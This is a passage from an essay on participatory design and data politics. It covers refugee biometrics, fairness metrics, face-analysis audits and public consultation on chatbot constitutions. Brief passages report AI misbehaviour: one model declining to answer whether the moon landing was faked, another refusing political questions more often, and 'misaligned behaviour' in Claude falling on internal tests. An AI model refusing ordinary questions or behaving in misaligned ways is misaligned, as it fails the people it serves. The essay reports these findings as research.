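People who depend on public services face this problem all the time. Our Data Bodies, a project by organisers and researchers including Eubanks, held nearly 135 interviews in marginalised neighbourhoods of Charlotte, Detroit and Los Angeles. Petty, Saba and colleagues (2018) report in *Reclaiming our data* that residents felt forced to trade their data for basic needs, and that old records, including mistaken ones, kept costing them housing and jobs. Residents wanted privacy, but also wanted institutions to see and hear them as whole human beings. Petty and colleagues add that records follow these residents for far longer than they follow better-off people. This is plausible, but establishing it would require interviews with better-off people. The project turned its findings into a *Digital Defense Playbook*, which Allied Media Projects describes as a tool for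 popular education.

D'Ignazio and Klein use the term "paradox of exposure" for the double bind in which the people who stand to gain most from being counted may also be the people it puts in most danger.

The Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority from Myanmar, have suffered both from being left uncounted and from being registered. In Myanmar's 2014 census, officials would not record anyone as Rohingya, and about a million people went uncounted. After the army drove more than 700,000 of them into Bangladesh in 2017, the Bangladeshi government and the UN refugee agency registered the refugees with photographs, fingerprints and iris scans, and gave each family a card that it needed to get aid. In November 2018 refugees went on strike against the cards, partly because they feared that their data would reach Myanmar.

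They were right. Human Rights Watch reported in 2021 that Bangladesh had given Myanmar the details of at least 830,000 refugees, including biometric data, to assess who might return. It interviewed 24 refugees, and all but one said that nobody had told them their data would be used for anything but aid. The UN refugee agency replied that its staff had asked permission to share the data, and that people who refused still got help. Twenty-four interviews can't show what staff told everyone else, but a family that needs food may not believe it can safely refuse. By the time of the report, the army accused of driving the refugees out had seized power in Myanmar.

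In the United States, the danger came from a new use of existing records. Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, keeps addresses to run the scheme. It generally excludes immigrants without legal status, but it can pay for their emergency care, including childbirth, so some are in its files. In July 2025 the Associated Press reported an agreement giving immigration officers access to the personal data of all 79 million people enrolled. Several states sued, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the use of data from those states. In December the judge let the government share basic details such as addresses and immigration status, but not medical information.

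Patients can avoid this risk only by avoiding care, and people do stay away when they are frightened. In 2018, when the government planned to count the use of benefits against applicants for permanent residence, one in seven adults in immigrant families told the Urban Institute that someone in the family had avoided a public programme.

Being left out of the figures also has drawbacks. In January 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop asking about gender identity, and they removed the question from surveys on health and crime. The question had only recently begun to produce results. A 2023 federal survey of high-school students gave the first national figures for transgender teenagers, who made up about 3 per cent of students. Around a quarter of them had attempted suicide in the previous year, compared with 5 per cent of other boys and 11 per cent of other girls. Without the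 question, researchers can't use these surveys to learn whether that gap is growing or whether a prevention programme has narrowed it, and they can't collect the missing data later.

Counterdata fill only part of the gap. More than 92,000 people answered the 2022 US Trans Survey, which transgender advocates run, but they were volunteers, so the results are a poor guide to how common any problem is among transgender people.

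### What makes a count dangerous?

The cases differ in ways that help to decide whether to be counted.

| Record | Who holds it | Can it reach a hostile authority? | Does it identify people? | What people got from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rohingya registration | Bangladesh and the UN refugee agency | Yes, Bangladesh sent it to one | Yes | Aid, and some proof of identity |
| Medicaid files | US federal and state governments | Yes, within limits set by a court | Yes | Medical care |
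| LAPD offender list | The police | They already had it | Yes | More police attention |
| Student health survey | US federal government | Yes, but it has no names | Rarely | Evidence for prevention, if officials act on it |

The case for refusal is strongest for the offender list, because the people on it got nothing in return, and weakest for the student survey. In July 2025, while federal agencies were dropping gender identity from their surveys, the Justice Department sent more than 20 subpoenas to doctors and clinics that treat transgender minors, and some demanded patients' names. The government was giving up data that could guide help for transgender people as a group while seeking records that identified individual patients. A judge in Boston threw out one of the subpoenas that September, but hospitals can't be sure that other challenges will succeed.

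Removing names doesn't always protect people. A school of 300 pupils would have about ten transgender pupils at the national rate, and a table that splits them by year and ethnicity could easily identify one child. Totals can also endanger a whole group. In 1942 the US Census Bureau gave the army counts of Japanese Americans for small areas, which helped it plan their removal to camps. Congress suspended the confidentiality of census records the same year, and in 1943 the bureau handed over some names as well. Not collecting names therefore protects people better than promising to keep them confidential.

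Even the formal owner of data may not control them. Rogelberg reports that an audit in Oxnard, California, found that a nationwide search feature had let outside agencies query the police department's Flock data without its knowledge, although the department had set its system to prevent this. In Dayton, Ohio, police found that outside bodies had run over 7,000 searches related to immigration enforcement. The LAPD maintains that nobody used its Flock data to help immigration officers.

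Most people who refuse data collection would accept some distinction of this kind. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's *Organizing against and exposing LAPD's use of data to criminalize communities* includes the remark "It's not that we think data can never be useful". The feminicide databases also fit the distinction, because activists, not police, decide what to record.

### Who designs the system if its critics refuse?

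If everyone with scruples refuses to help, people without scruples will design the system. The Axon trial is going ahead whether or not the Coalition approves, and a critic involved in the design might at least get the police to delete records of innocent drivers within a few days.

Cifor and colleagues accept some of this. They commit to entering "ethically compromised spaces like the academy and industry" in order to subvert them and open them to others. The Coalition would answer that insiders rarely change much, and that the police use their presence to win approval. It could also point out that outsiders influence design. In July 2026 the LAPD sought the kind of terms from Flock that a reformer would want, after months of pressure from people who wanted no contract at all. Dozens of other American cities had dropped Flock within the year, so the Coalition can't claim all the credit.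 Still, the episode suggests that negotiators do better when somebody outside is threatening to stop the project entirely.

That threat works only if many people make it or if those making it have a vote. Cifor and colleagues acknowledge that "not everyone can safely refuse". Renu couldn't, and the ministry might never have noticed if she had. But if all the workers who do the face scans refused, the ministry would have to negotiate with them or find another way to hand out rations.

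## The case for experts, elected governments and broad consultation

Many people who think the ration scan failed Renu would not boycott it or let the women in the queue design it. They might want engineers to test it on women who have just given birth and publish the failure rate. They might want parliament to decide whether a hungry person should need a face scan at all, or want the developers of such software to ask thousands of people what it should do. All these views can come from concern for marginalised communities, but they give those communities less direct say than Costanza-Chock would.

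### Testing against a standard

One argument for relying on experts is that they can find errors a workshop may miss. If a face scan fails 2 per cent of women, there is a 78 per cent chance that it has failed none of the women in a workshop of twelve. Even if it has failed one of them, the group can't tell from her case whether it fails darker-skinned women more often. A researcher can test this with 5,000 photographs. A published standard also protects people who have no time for meetings, and a regulator can apply it to every product on the market.

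The researcher first has to choose a measure of fairness. One measure is equal selection rates, where a system selects the same share of each group. Another is equal error rates, where it makes each kind of mistake equally often in each group. These two measures can conflict.

A hypothetical benefits office uses software to decide which applications to check. It has 100 applications from citizens, 10 of them with mistakes, and 100 from foreign residents, 20 of them with mistakes.

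| Software | Group | Applications checked | Accurate applications checked | Mistakes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | Citizens | 10 | 0 of 90 | 0 of 10 |
| Makes no errors | Foreign residents | 20 | 0 of 80 | 0 of 20 |
| Checks 15 from each group | Citizens | 15 | 5 of 90 | 0 of 10 |
| Checks 15 from each group | Foreign residents | 15 | 0 of 80 | 5 of 20 |

Error-free software has equal error rates for both groups, but it selects foreign residents twice as often as citizens. To equalise the selection rates, the office has to select five citizens who did nothing wrong and pass over five foreign residents who made mistakes.

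Better engineering can't remove this conflict. Let *p* be the share of a group's applications that contain mistakes, *t* the share of those that the software flags, and *f* the share of accurate applications that it flags. The group's selection rate is then *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*). If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups, their selection rates differ by (*t* − *f*)(*p*₁ − *p*₂). This difference is zero only if the groups make mistakes equally often or if *t* equals *f*, in which case the software is no better than random selection at finding mistakes.

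An expert can therefore tell the office the drawbacks of each choice, but which to choose depends on what a check does to people. Foreign residents may welcome extra checks if they mean a helpful phone call, but not if they stop payments at once, as in the Netherlands. The figures also don't show why foreign residents make more mistakes. Perhaps the form is available only in Dutch, a problem that people who struggled with it could have pointed out to the office.

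### An audit of face analysis

Measurement has a famous success to its credit. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that labelled faces as male or female. Two existing collections of test photographs consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, so they gathered official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist classified each person's skin on a six-point scale. The software mislabelled these percentages of each group:

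| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Everyone | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |

Darker-skinned women made up 21 per cent of the faces but between 61 and 72 per cent of the errors. A buyer who saw only the bottom row would have missed this and might have thought the products passable. The African portraits were generally of lower quality than the European ones, which might have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore also examined the South African portraits alone, which were about as sharp as the European ones, and the gap remained. Every South African whom Microsoft's software mislabelled was a darker-skinned woman.

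*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test. Within seven months of the first audit, all three named companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had dropped by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, still mislabelled 31.4 and 22.5 per cent of darker-skinned women. This suggests that public naming worked but doesn't prove it, because nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos earlier, and the named companies may have prepared for a test they already knew about. The figures also describe products from 2017 and 2018, so they are weak evidence of how the companies' current products perform.

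Vethman, Smit and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Beyond the Algorithmic Frame*, complain that many engineers cite this audit but propose only ways to equalise errors. They ask whether a Black woman whom the police have profiled would care that errors were more equally distributed if she had little chance to contest them. She would presumably want fewer errors too, but a lower error rate would not get her a hearing. The audit also grew out of Buolamwini's own trouble with such software. An advocate of expertise can accept this and reply that Buolamwini's experience suggested the hypothesis, but the companies acted because of the audit's figures.

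The case for measurement would be much weaker if systems repeatedly passed careful audits and then failed people in ways those people could have predicted in an afternoon's conversation. This happened on a small scale with the feminicide classifier, which did well in its test and then failed the Sovereign Bodies Institute. But a better test, using articles from the Institute's own database, would probably have revealed the problem.

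### Leaving public systems to elected bodies

If no formula can settle which measure of fairness to use, someone has to choose, and many people think it should be a body that voters can remove. A benefits office spends public money and can force people to comply. Every citizen can vote, at least indirectly, on who runs the office, and can take it to court. An advocacy group answers to its members or funders, and volunteers tend to be people with free time. According to *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), teams that are short of time often consult stand-ins for the people affected, and the selection can leave out a community's more marginalised members. If a panel of tenants makes a bad decision about a city's housing software, the tenants who weren't on it can't remove the panel. A legislature must also pay for food, clinics and schools out of one budget, so it has to weigh claims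 that a group with a single cause can ignore.

The political philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes calls to involve more people in more decisions about AI. He argues that wide participation duplicates existing institutions, uses resources in ways that create new injustices, and is the wrong remedy for the injustices that inspire it. As Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) explain in *Beyond Participatory AI*, part of his reasoning is that participation is slow and expensive and may produce worse-informed decisions, so it needs a justification. Coercion or a pervasive effect on people's lives could provide one. But Himmelreich thinks AI coerces people only where an institution, such as a court, already did so, and that the pervasive effects come from the society around the software. He would rather make administrative and executive bodies more democratic.

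*Power to the People?* (2022) broadly favours participation but accepts some of these arguments. It warns that exercises run by private companies "cannot stand in for democratic politics", and that matters such as the coercive enforcement of law need stronger forms of legitimacy.

One objection to relying on elected bodies is that they have often failed small minorities. A group that makes up 1 per cent of voters rarely decides an election, and some of the people most affected can't vote at all. Parents without Dutch citizenship, whom the Dutch model penalised, had no vote in national elections, and for years the courts didn't help them either. Vethman and colleagues also mention a French system for detecting welfare fraud that disproportionately flagged immigrants and people on low incomes. In India, an elected government went ahead with the face scan after the unions' warning.

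The Dutch parliament eventually investigated and the cabinet resigned, which no participatory workshop could have achieved. But this came years after flagged families had lost their payments.

Maas and Moreno Inglés also reject Himmelreich's claim about coercion, because people can't opt out of the AI that hospitals, banks and courts now use. This argument is convincing for a ration scan but less so for film recommendations. They want representative groups, rather than everyone, to take part, and the law to give participation "teeth". They think real control would include the power to stop a system from being built. Himmelreich could accept a fair amount of this, since a legislature would have to grant that power and could take it back.

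Other critics doubt that existing institutions are independent enough to govern AI. *Democratizing AI from a Sociotechnical Perspective* argues that people who would leave AI to democratic institutions underestimate how much AI already influences those institutions. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, describe eight sceptical arguments as misconceptions, although they accept that democratising AI may have real drawbacks. An essay published by Publix admits that democracies are slow and prone to misinformation, and calls truth-seeking journalists and activists "the essential catalyst" for making them work, which gives activists an important role without treating them as elected representatives.

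A comparison between cities could test the case for elected authority. Some cities would give residents' boards a binding share in decisions about welfare software, and the rest would leave those decisions to councillors and courts. If wrongly accused foreign residents got their money back sooner in the cities with boards, and nobody else did worse, the claim that such boards are redundant would be hard to defend.

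### A vote on a chatbot's principles

No parliament represents everyone who uses a popular chatbot. Campaigners want a "Citizens' Track" in the United Nations' talks on AI, and Connected by Data's *Reflections from an Expo Booth* (2026) describes promoting the idea at a summit in Geneva in July. Few visitors to the booth had any power over the talks, and several thought it was selling software to track people's citizenship status.

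In the meantime the developers decide, and one proposal is that they should first consult the public widely. The main argument is that a workshop can improve one tool for one community, whereas a change to a popular chatbot's default behaviour affects everyone who uses it, including people no researcher would invite to a workshop.

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, tried this at Anthropic, together with the Collective Intelligence Project. Anthropic trained its models with a "constitution", which was then a list of principles in ordinary language. The model compares possible answers, judges which fits a principle better, and learns from those judgements. The researchers replaced Anthropic's list with one from the public:

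1. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who were representative in age, gender, income and region. It could not track race. The researchers screened out people who knew nothing about generative AI.
2. Participants voted on short statements and could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers had removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant entries, 275 statements remained.
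3. Software sorted the participants into two groups that tended to vote alike. Each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other. If 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other agreed, the score was 0.72.
4. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, as many as Anthropic's list contained. The cut-off turned out to be 0.723, so the statement in the example would have just missed it.
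5. They reworded the statements as instructions and trained one model on them and another on Anthropic's list, with everything else the same.

About half the ideas in the two lists overlapped. The public's list put more emphasis on impartiality, answers that are easy to understand, and adapting to people with disabilities.

The model trained on it showed less social bias than the other model on all nine dimensions of a standard test that uses ambiguous questions to detect stereotyping. The improvement was comparatively large for disability. The two models scored almost the same in language and mathematics, and people who tried both found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why it was real, while the other declined to answer. The public's model refused political questions more often, and its answers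 matched the views of American political groups, from very conservative to very liberal, slightly less well.

This is a good result for consultation, since bias fell with little downside, but it is less clear why it fell. Huang and colleagues did not directly measure whether either model followed its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such models follow a particular principle. A different list of principles written by experts might have reduced bias just as much.

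*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the method is still a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the scores protects a minority only if its members vote alike and are numerous enough for the software to give them their own group. If ten wheelchair users had all been placed in the smaller of the two groups, which had 386 members, and had all rejected a statement, they would have lowered that group's agreement by less than three percentage points. The outcome on disability therefore depended on the other participants, who happened to be considerate.

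### Forty-four people in four communities

Google DeepMind's *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) consulted far fewer people, through eight 90-minute online discussions with 44 Americans in total. The participants were 12 women, 12 Southeast Asians, 11 African Americans and 9 Latinos, and each received $150.

They discussed invented conversations in which a chatbot's answers were questionable but not obviously offensive. In one, a user from rural Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship, and the chatbot replies that five years as a software engineer mean the user is "no longer considered underprivileged". One comment was that such an answer could put someone off higher education, and another was that the chatbot should have admitted it couldn't tell.

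The researchers turned the comments into 38 rules and compared them with the rules developers had published for Anthropic's Claude, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. The table gives the percentage of each set in some of the main categories.

| Type of rule | The four communities | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid harm | 10.6 | 30.5 | 37.5 | 73.3 |
| Be impartial | 21.3 | 0.0 | 4.2 | 0.0 |
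| Be helpful | 19.1 | 4.9 | 16.7 | 6.7 |
| Be humble | 12.8 | 4.9 | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| Be factual | 10.6 | 2.4 | 8.3 | 6.7 |
| Respect rights | 0.0 | 11.0 | 0.0 | 13.3 |

The low figure for avoiding harm is probably misleading. The researchers left out the most toxic conversations to spare the participants, who therefore had little reason to ask for rules against threats or abuse.

The study also had no comparison group of other Americans. The thousand people in Anthropic's experiment also wanted more impartiality than the developers did, so the table may mostly show a difference between developers and the public, rather than between marginalised communities and everyone else. The discussions added detail. When a chatbot attributed the shortage of African Americans in technology to the "digital divide", one participant called the answer only partly correct, because state administrations "don't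 provide the same services to black schools".

Supporters of broad consultation should want a blind test in which people from a small community compare a chatbot trained on their own rules with one trained on the public's. A strong preference for their own would mean that a large survey had missed something important to them. If they could hardly tell the two apart, separate workshops would be difficult to justify for chatbots. Bergman and colleagues produced a list of rules but did not train a model, so their study can't show which chatbot people would prefer.

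### Consultation in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI has since consulted people outside the United States. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that over 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of several prompts on sensitive subjects. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. This may overstate how well the Model Spec matches people's views, because the model had already learned from data about human preferences. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience.

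OpenAI's researchers, partly with the help of a model, turned the disagreements into proposed changes. The company adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not ask the participants whether the proposals matched what they had meant, and it had recruited only people who could read English. OpenAI doubted that a process with so many automated steps would have enough legitimacy. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), which argues against replacing votes with AI summaries of public opinion, suggests a reason: people can hold an official or a judge, but not a program, morally responsible for misapplying a principle.

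Anthropic has moved away from the kind of list that the thousand Americans voted on. Nolan (2026) reports that the company's new constitution, published in January 2026, explains to the model why it should act in certain ways. An argument is harder to vote on than a rule such as "be respectful". Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes talks with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The company hopes these talks might inform the constitution.

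One of these discussions, about how a mentor can act as an outside conscience, led to an experiment in which Claude could call up a reminder of its ethical commitments during a task. Misaligned behaviour fell markedly on several internal tests. Outsiders' ideas can therefore affect how the model behaves, though these outsiders were scholars and the company decided what to try.

The company has also consulted on a much larger scale. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI interviewer questioned Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages, so the study left out anyone who can't or won't use Claude. Anthropic (2026) also commissioned a YouGov survey of 51,993 Americans, which included non-users. In that survey, 71 per cent wanted the government to be involved in developing and regulating AI, but only 20 per cent trusted the federal government to make decisions about it. Independent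 experts were the most trusted, at 43 per cent, and AI companies the least, at 15 per cent. The published results include no figure for community organisations.

A sample of that size would include about 520 people from a group that makes up 1 per cent of the population. That is enough to learn what they think if somebody analyses their answers separately, but they still count for 1 per cent of the overall result. *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* (2024), a commentary on an earlier OpenAI programme that funded experiments in "democratic inputs", found that only one team had specifically recruited disabled people and people from the global south, whom representative samples may neglect. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021) warns that the word "representative" can itself give a process legitimacy it hasn't earned, which is one form of participation-washing.

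The commentary on OpenAI's programme also argues that a process isn't democratic unless its result is binding. In *What's Democratic About 'Democratizing AI'?*, Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and colleagues also criticise companies that use the language of democracy without providing for collective government. A company could partly meet this objection by publishing its legal and safety limits in advance and promising to adopt any change within them that, say, 80 per cent of participants supported. But it would still choose the limits, the participants and the questions.

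## Does the knowledge of affected people make better systems?

Gakirah Barnes, a 17-year-old who posted often on Twitter, was shot dead in Chicago in 2014. Desmond Patton, a social work scholar, began to study her posts and those of her contacts, hoping that software could help outreach workers step in before an online quarrel ended in a shooting. But outsiders misread the posts. A line that looked like a threat might be a rap lyric, and an unfamiliar name might belong to a dead friend. So Patton's team hired young former gang members to explain what the posts meant.

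They clearly knew things the researchers didn't. It doesn't follow that affected people's judgement should outweigh other people's, or that involving them makes a system work better, though supporters of participation often draw both conclusions from cases like this. Someone who recognises the lyric may be no better than a researcher at predicting who will shoot, and good advice can get lost when a programmer turns it into labels.

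### Harding on where questions come from

People who want to give affected people's judgement more weight often cite standpoint theory, but Harding (1993), its best-known defender, makes a narrower claim in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*. Her argument starts from a weakness in scientific method. When several teams repeat an experiment, differences in their results will reveal a prejudice that only some of them hold, but not one they all share, however careful they are. Most researchers belong to advantaged groups, so they share many assumptions.

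Harding's remedy is to begin research from the lives of people lower in the social hierarchy. One of her examples comes from the sociologist Dorothy Smith. Women do most of the work of looking after bodies and homes, which frees men for abstract work. The better women do this work, the less men notice that it is work. A sociologist who starts from women's daily lives will ask who gave them this work and how the economy would function without it.

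In Harding's account, marginalised lives supply the problems and the research agenda, but "not the solutions". Renu's life leads us to ask why a ration system sends its password to a phone she doesn't have, but the answer is probably in the ministry's files. Anyone can start from such a life, even someone who hasn't lived it. Harding points out that Hegel was never a slave, though he thought the relation between master and slave was clearer from the slave's side. She considers starting from marginalised lives necessary but not sufficient for the greatest objectivity.

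The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* quotes Harding's remark that a standpoint takes struggle and "is not something that anyone can have simply by claiming it". Milanovich (2025), in *Distinguishing Situated Knowledge and Standpoint Theory*, illustrates how a standpoint differs from situated knowledge with an example from the philosopher Briana Toole. Elsabeth, a student who uses a wheelchair, reports in a college survey which doors lack automatic buttons, while her classmate Janie has noticed no problem. Elsabeth knows more than Janie but doesn't yet have a standpoint. She might reach one by working out with others where her knowledge comes from, and perhaps by discovering that trans students also need safe, accessible bathrooms. The college could fix the doors even if she never reached a standpoint. Similarly, in much participatory machine learning, designers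 want what people know from daily life and don't ask for an analysis of society.

The philosopher Liam Kofi Bright objects that someone must decide who has achieved a standpoint, and that academics will tend to recognise one in people who agree with them. As Milanovich explains, Bright would define a group's standpoint as whatever view would win a majority vote among its affected members. Bright supports this with Condorcet's jury theorem. If 101 people judge independently and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. But if each has a 40 per cent chance, this falls to about 2 per cent. Milanovich replies that misinformation and advertising reach marginalised people too, so a majority may hold beliefs that a leader ought to challenge.

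The theorem suggests that both can be right, depending on the question. Wheelchair users will nearly always be right about whether they can open a door, but they have no special insight into what a lift costs. Designers should probably prefer Bright's definition because it makes unwelcome answers harder to ignore. When Black residents of Detroit said they felt safer with police-linked cameras, a campaigner could have replied that they hadn't yet achieved a standpoint. Milanovich would limit this danger by requiring a standpoint to rest on what the group really believes.

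### Antony's bias paradox

In *The Importance of Being Partial*, Antony (2022) restates what she calls the bias paradox. Feminist critics argued that nobody can be impartial because all knowledge comes from a limited position, yet they also criticised male scholars for bias. If impartiality is impossible, it is hard to say what was wrong with the men's bias, or why anyone should prefer a different one. Similarly, if engineers' labels for training data reflect one position and tenants' labels another, the fact that both are partial gives a designer no reason to replace the engineers' labels with the tenants'.

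The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two replies. Kristina Rolin argues that the paradox rests on the mistaken assumption that we need a standard independent of every position. People can judge a claim against beliefs that nobody in the discussion has reason to doubt, and they can question those beliefs later. Rebecca Kukla argues that people can perceive some things best from a particular social position, so being in that position can help to justify a belief. Rolin's reply works well when the two sides have enough in common. For example, a landlord and a tenant can both read the date on an eviction notice, but her reply helps less if they disagree about what counts as an eviction.

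Antony argues that people need biases. Children hear too little speech to work out grammar from evidence alone, so they must be born inclined towards some rules over others. Generalising from a few striking cases is useful with ticks, since few carry Lyme disease but all are worth avoiding. The same habit does harm when people apply it to Muslims after a terrorist attack. Antony therefore thinks that whether a bias is good or bad depends on the environment in which it operates. She thinks inquiry is objective to the extent that the inquirers don't care which answer turns out to be true, and that the best way to protect this objectivity is to include people with different interests, so that no group with a common interest controls the work.

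The knowledge of affected people is a strong reason to involve them in systems that companies and ministries now control. But they should not have sole control, because they have interests of their own. A claimant wants the software to find her eligible, just as the ministry wants to save money. Some affected people do want accurate results. For example, a mother who gives her child tap water wants to know whether it is safe.

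### Who gets into the room

Tilton and Toole, in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Epistemology of Deference*, describe deference as recognising that someone else is better placed to answer a question and accepting their judgement as one's own. Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò, in *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, argues against making this a habit. The essay begins with Helen, a journalist who offered him a story because he is Black and she is not. Táíwò is a professor whose Nigerian parents entered the United States as skilled workers, and he had not grown up in the kind of poor neighbourhood she had in mind. If he had, he writes, "we probably wouldn't have been on the phone together". Deferring to whoever is in the room therefore favours the best-placed members of a group, who can come to control its agenda and resources, a problem Táíwò calls elite capture.

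To find participants, the organisers Cooper and Zafiroglu interviewed relied heavily on groups they already knew. They often struggled to reach people who are affected by a system but don't use it. For example, one said that patients were nowhere near taking part in developing an algorithm for a diagnostic tool. Cooper and Zafiroglu looked for projects that other researchers recommended, so ordinary projects may well do worse.

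Táíwò accepts that deference is often better than what came before. In *Why You Ought to Defer*, Pearlman and Williams argue that people have a duty to defer when members of a marginalised group testify about their experience of marginalisation, unless other reasons outweigh it. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Táíwò had no experience of that neighbourhood to testify about. A designer who accepts the duty still has to find people who have the relevant experience.

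Táíwò prefers the example of Flint, Michigan, which changed its water supply in April 2014. Within a month, residents reported that their water was discoloured and had an alarming smell. The state's environment department, which had fifty trained scientists, insisted the water was safe. It later reported lead levels within the federal limit by leaving out two contaminated samples. Residents recruited outside scientists with laboratories, handed out sampling kits to their neighbours and proved the report false.

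The residents could tell that something was wrong with their water, but lead has no colour or smell, so they needed a laboratory to find out how much they were drinking. This fits Harding's view that marginalised lives supply questions more than answers. The case also shows why official expertise is not a safe substitute for what residents know, since someone who trusted only credentials would have believed the department.

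### Reading posts from Chicago

Patton's method, contextual analysis of social media, slows annotators down. They first write what they think a post means, then look at the author's earlier posts, the replies and recent events nearby before labelling it as aggression, loss or something else. Many of the annotators were social work students, and the young Chicagoans taught them local language and corrected their interpretations of the posts.

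*Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations* (Patton et al., 2019) compared how Chicago experts and graduate students labelled 1,851 tweets with images, and found that the two groups often read the same post differently. *Detecting Gang-Involved Escalation on Social Media Using Context* (Chang et al., 2018) found that a classifier detected aggression and loss significantly better when it also used recent posts by the post's author and their exchanges with other people.

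Both findings support Patton's emphasis on context, but neither isolates the young people's contribution to the software. To do that, the team would have had to train one classifier on the Chicagoans' labels and another on the students', then compare both classifiers' output with what happened next. The outsiders would also do better today with the help of a current language model, which knows a good deal of slang, though probably not a nickname coined last week for a dead friend.

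### Who labels, and who marks the labels

Larger studies of annotators have found that ratings vary with the raters' beliefs and identity. Sap and colleagues (2022), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, had 641 people rate online posts. Those who scored higher on a measure of racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black posts toxic, and more likely to call posts in African American English toxic. Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, asked African American raters, LGBTQ raters and raters from neither group to judge the same 25,500 comments. The raters' identity made a statistically significant difference to how they rated attacks on identity.

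*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski et al., 2023) found that giving a model facts such as an annotator's age and gender did not significantly improve its predictions of that person's labels. Groups can differ on average while their members vary so much that knowing someone's group is little help in predicting their views. This is a problem for projects that recruit one person to represent a community.

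*Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?* (Waseem, 2016) came closer to testing whether affected people's knowledge improves a system. It compared classifiers trained on labels from feminist and anti-racist activists with classifiers trained on labels from paid crowd workers, and the activists' labels gave better results. The activists were chosen for their knowledge of hate speech, not simply their identity, so the result is closer to Harding's idea of a standpoint that has to be achieved than to the idea that identity brings insight automatically. But a classifier's score measures how well it reproduces somebody's labels, and consistent labels are easier to reproduce even when they are wrong.

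Suppose two groups give the same label to 85 of 100 comments. A classifier that copies the first group perfectly scores 100 per cent against that group's labels and 85 per cent against the other's, and a perfect copy of the second group gets the reverse. Each group can truthfully report that its own classifier is better. This is a practical example of Antony's paradox, and more data won't resolve it.

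The standard for judging a system depends on its purpose. If Patton's software is meant to predict violence, researchers can compare its warnings with later shootings, without treating anyone's opinion as the standard. If a platform wants to remove comments that gay users find insulting, their judgement of what is insulting is the standard and should outweigh other people's. This argument doesn't give their judgement extra weight on how many moderators the platform can afford.

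### Sharing out food in Pittsburgh

Lee and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, worked with 412 Food Rescue, a charity whose volunteers carry surplus food from shops to organisations such as shelters and food pantries. Staff had been choosing the destinations by hand. The researchers wanted an algorithm that would balance short journeys against need, and had the people involved build it:

1. Staff, volunteers, donors and recipient organisations compared pairs of possible destinations, which differed in things like distance, local poverty and the time since the last donation.
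2. Software learned a model of each person's preferences from these choices. People could also write their own scoring rule, and then chose the model that represented them better.
3. When a donation arrived, every model ranked the possible destinations.
4. The algorithm combined the rankings with a Borda count, in which a destination gets no points for coming last, one for coming second to last, and so on up.

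Staff had 46 per cent of the voting weight, recipient organisations 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11. In this invented example, everyone in each group agrees, and some bread could go to any of three destinations.

| Group | Weight | First choice (2 points) | Second choice (1 point) | Last choice (0 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | Shelter | Pantry | Church |
| Recipient organisations | 24 | Pantry | Shelter | Church |
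| Volunteers | 19 | Church | Pantry | Shelter |
| Donors | 11 | Church | Pantry | Shelter |

The pantry gets 46 + 48 + 19 + 11 = 124 points, the shelter 116 and the church 60. The pantry wins despite having the fewest first choices because nobody ranks it last.

Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on records of past donations. Compared with the staff's own decisions, it sent more food to organisations in poorer areas with worse access to food, without making journeys longer. Staff also learned from the exercise that their decisions had been inconsistent. These are real improvements on the staff's decisions, but an economist with the same records could have written a formula that favoured poor areas, and it might have done as well.

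The weights are also better understood as a political compromise than as a measure of who knows most. Recipient organisations' knowledge does not explain why their share should be 24 per cent, and the people who eat the food had no group of their own.

### A safety test in Hindi

*Can Data Work be Reparative?* (Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor, 2026) studies Tattle, an Indian organisation that builds datasets about online abuse with people who have experienced it or work with its victims. Chandhiramowuli spent eight months with the organisation in 2024 and helped with one of its projects. The researchers also interviewed 12 contributors and staff.

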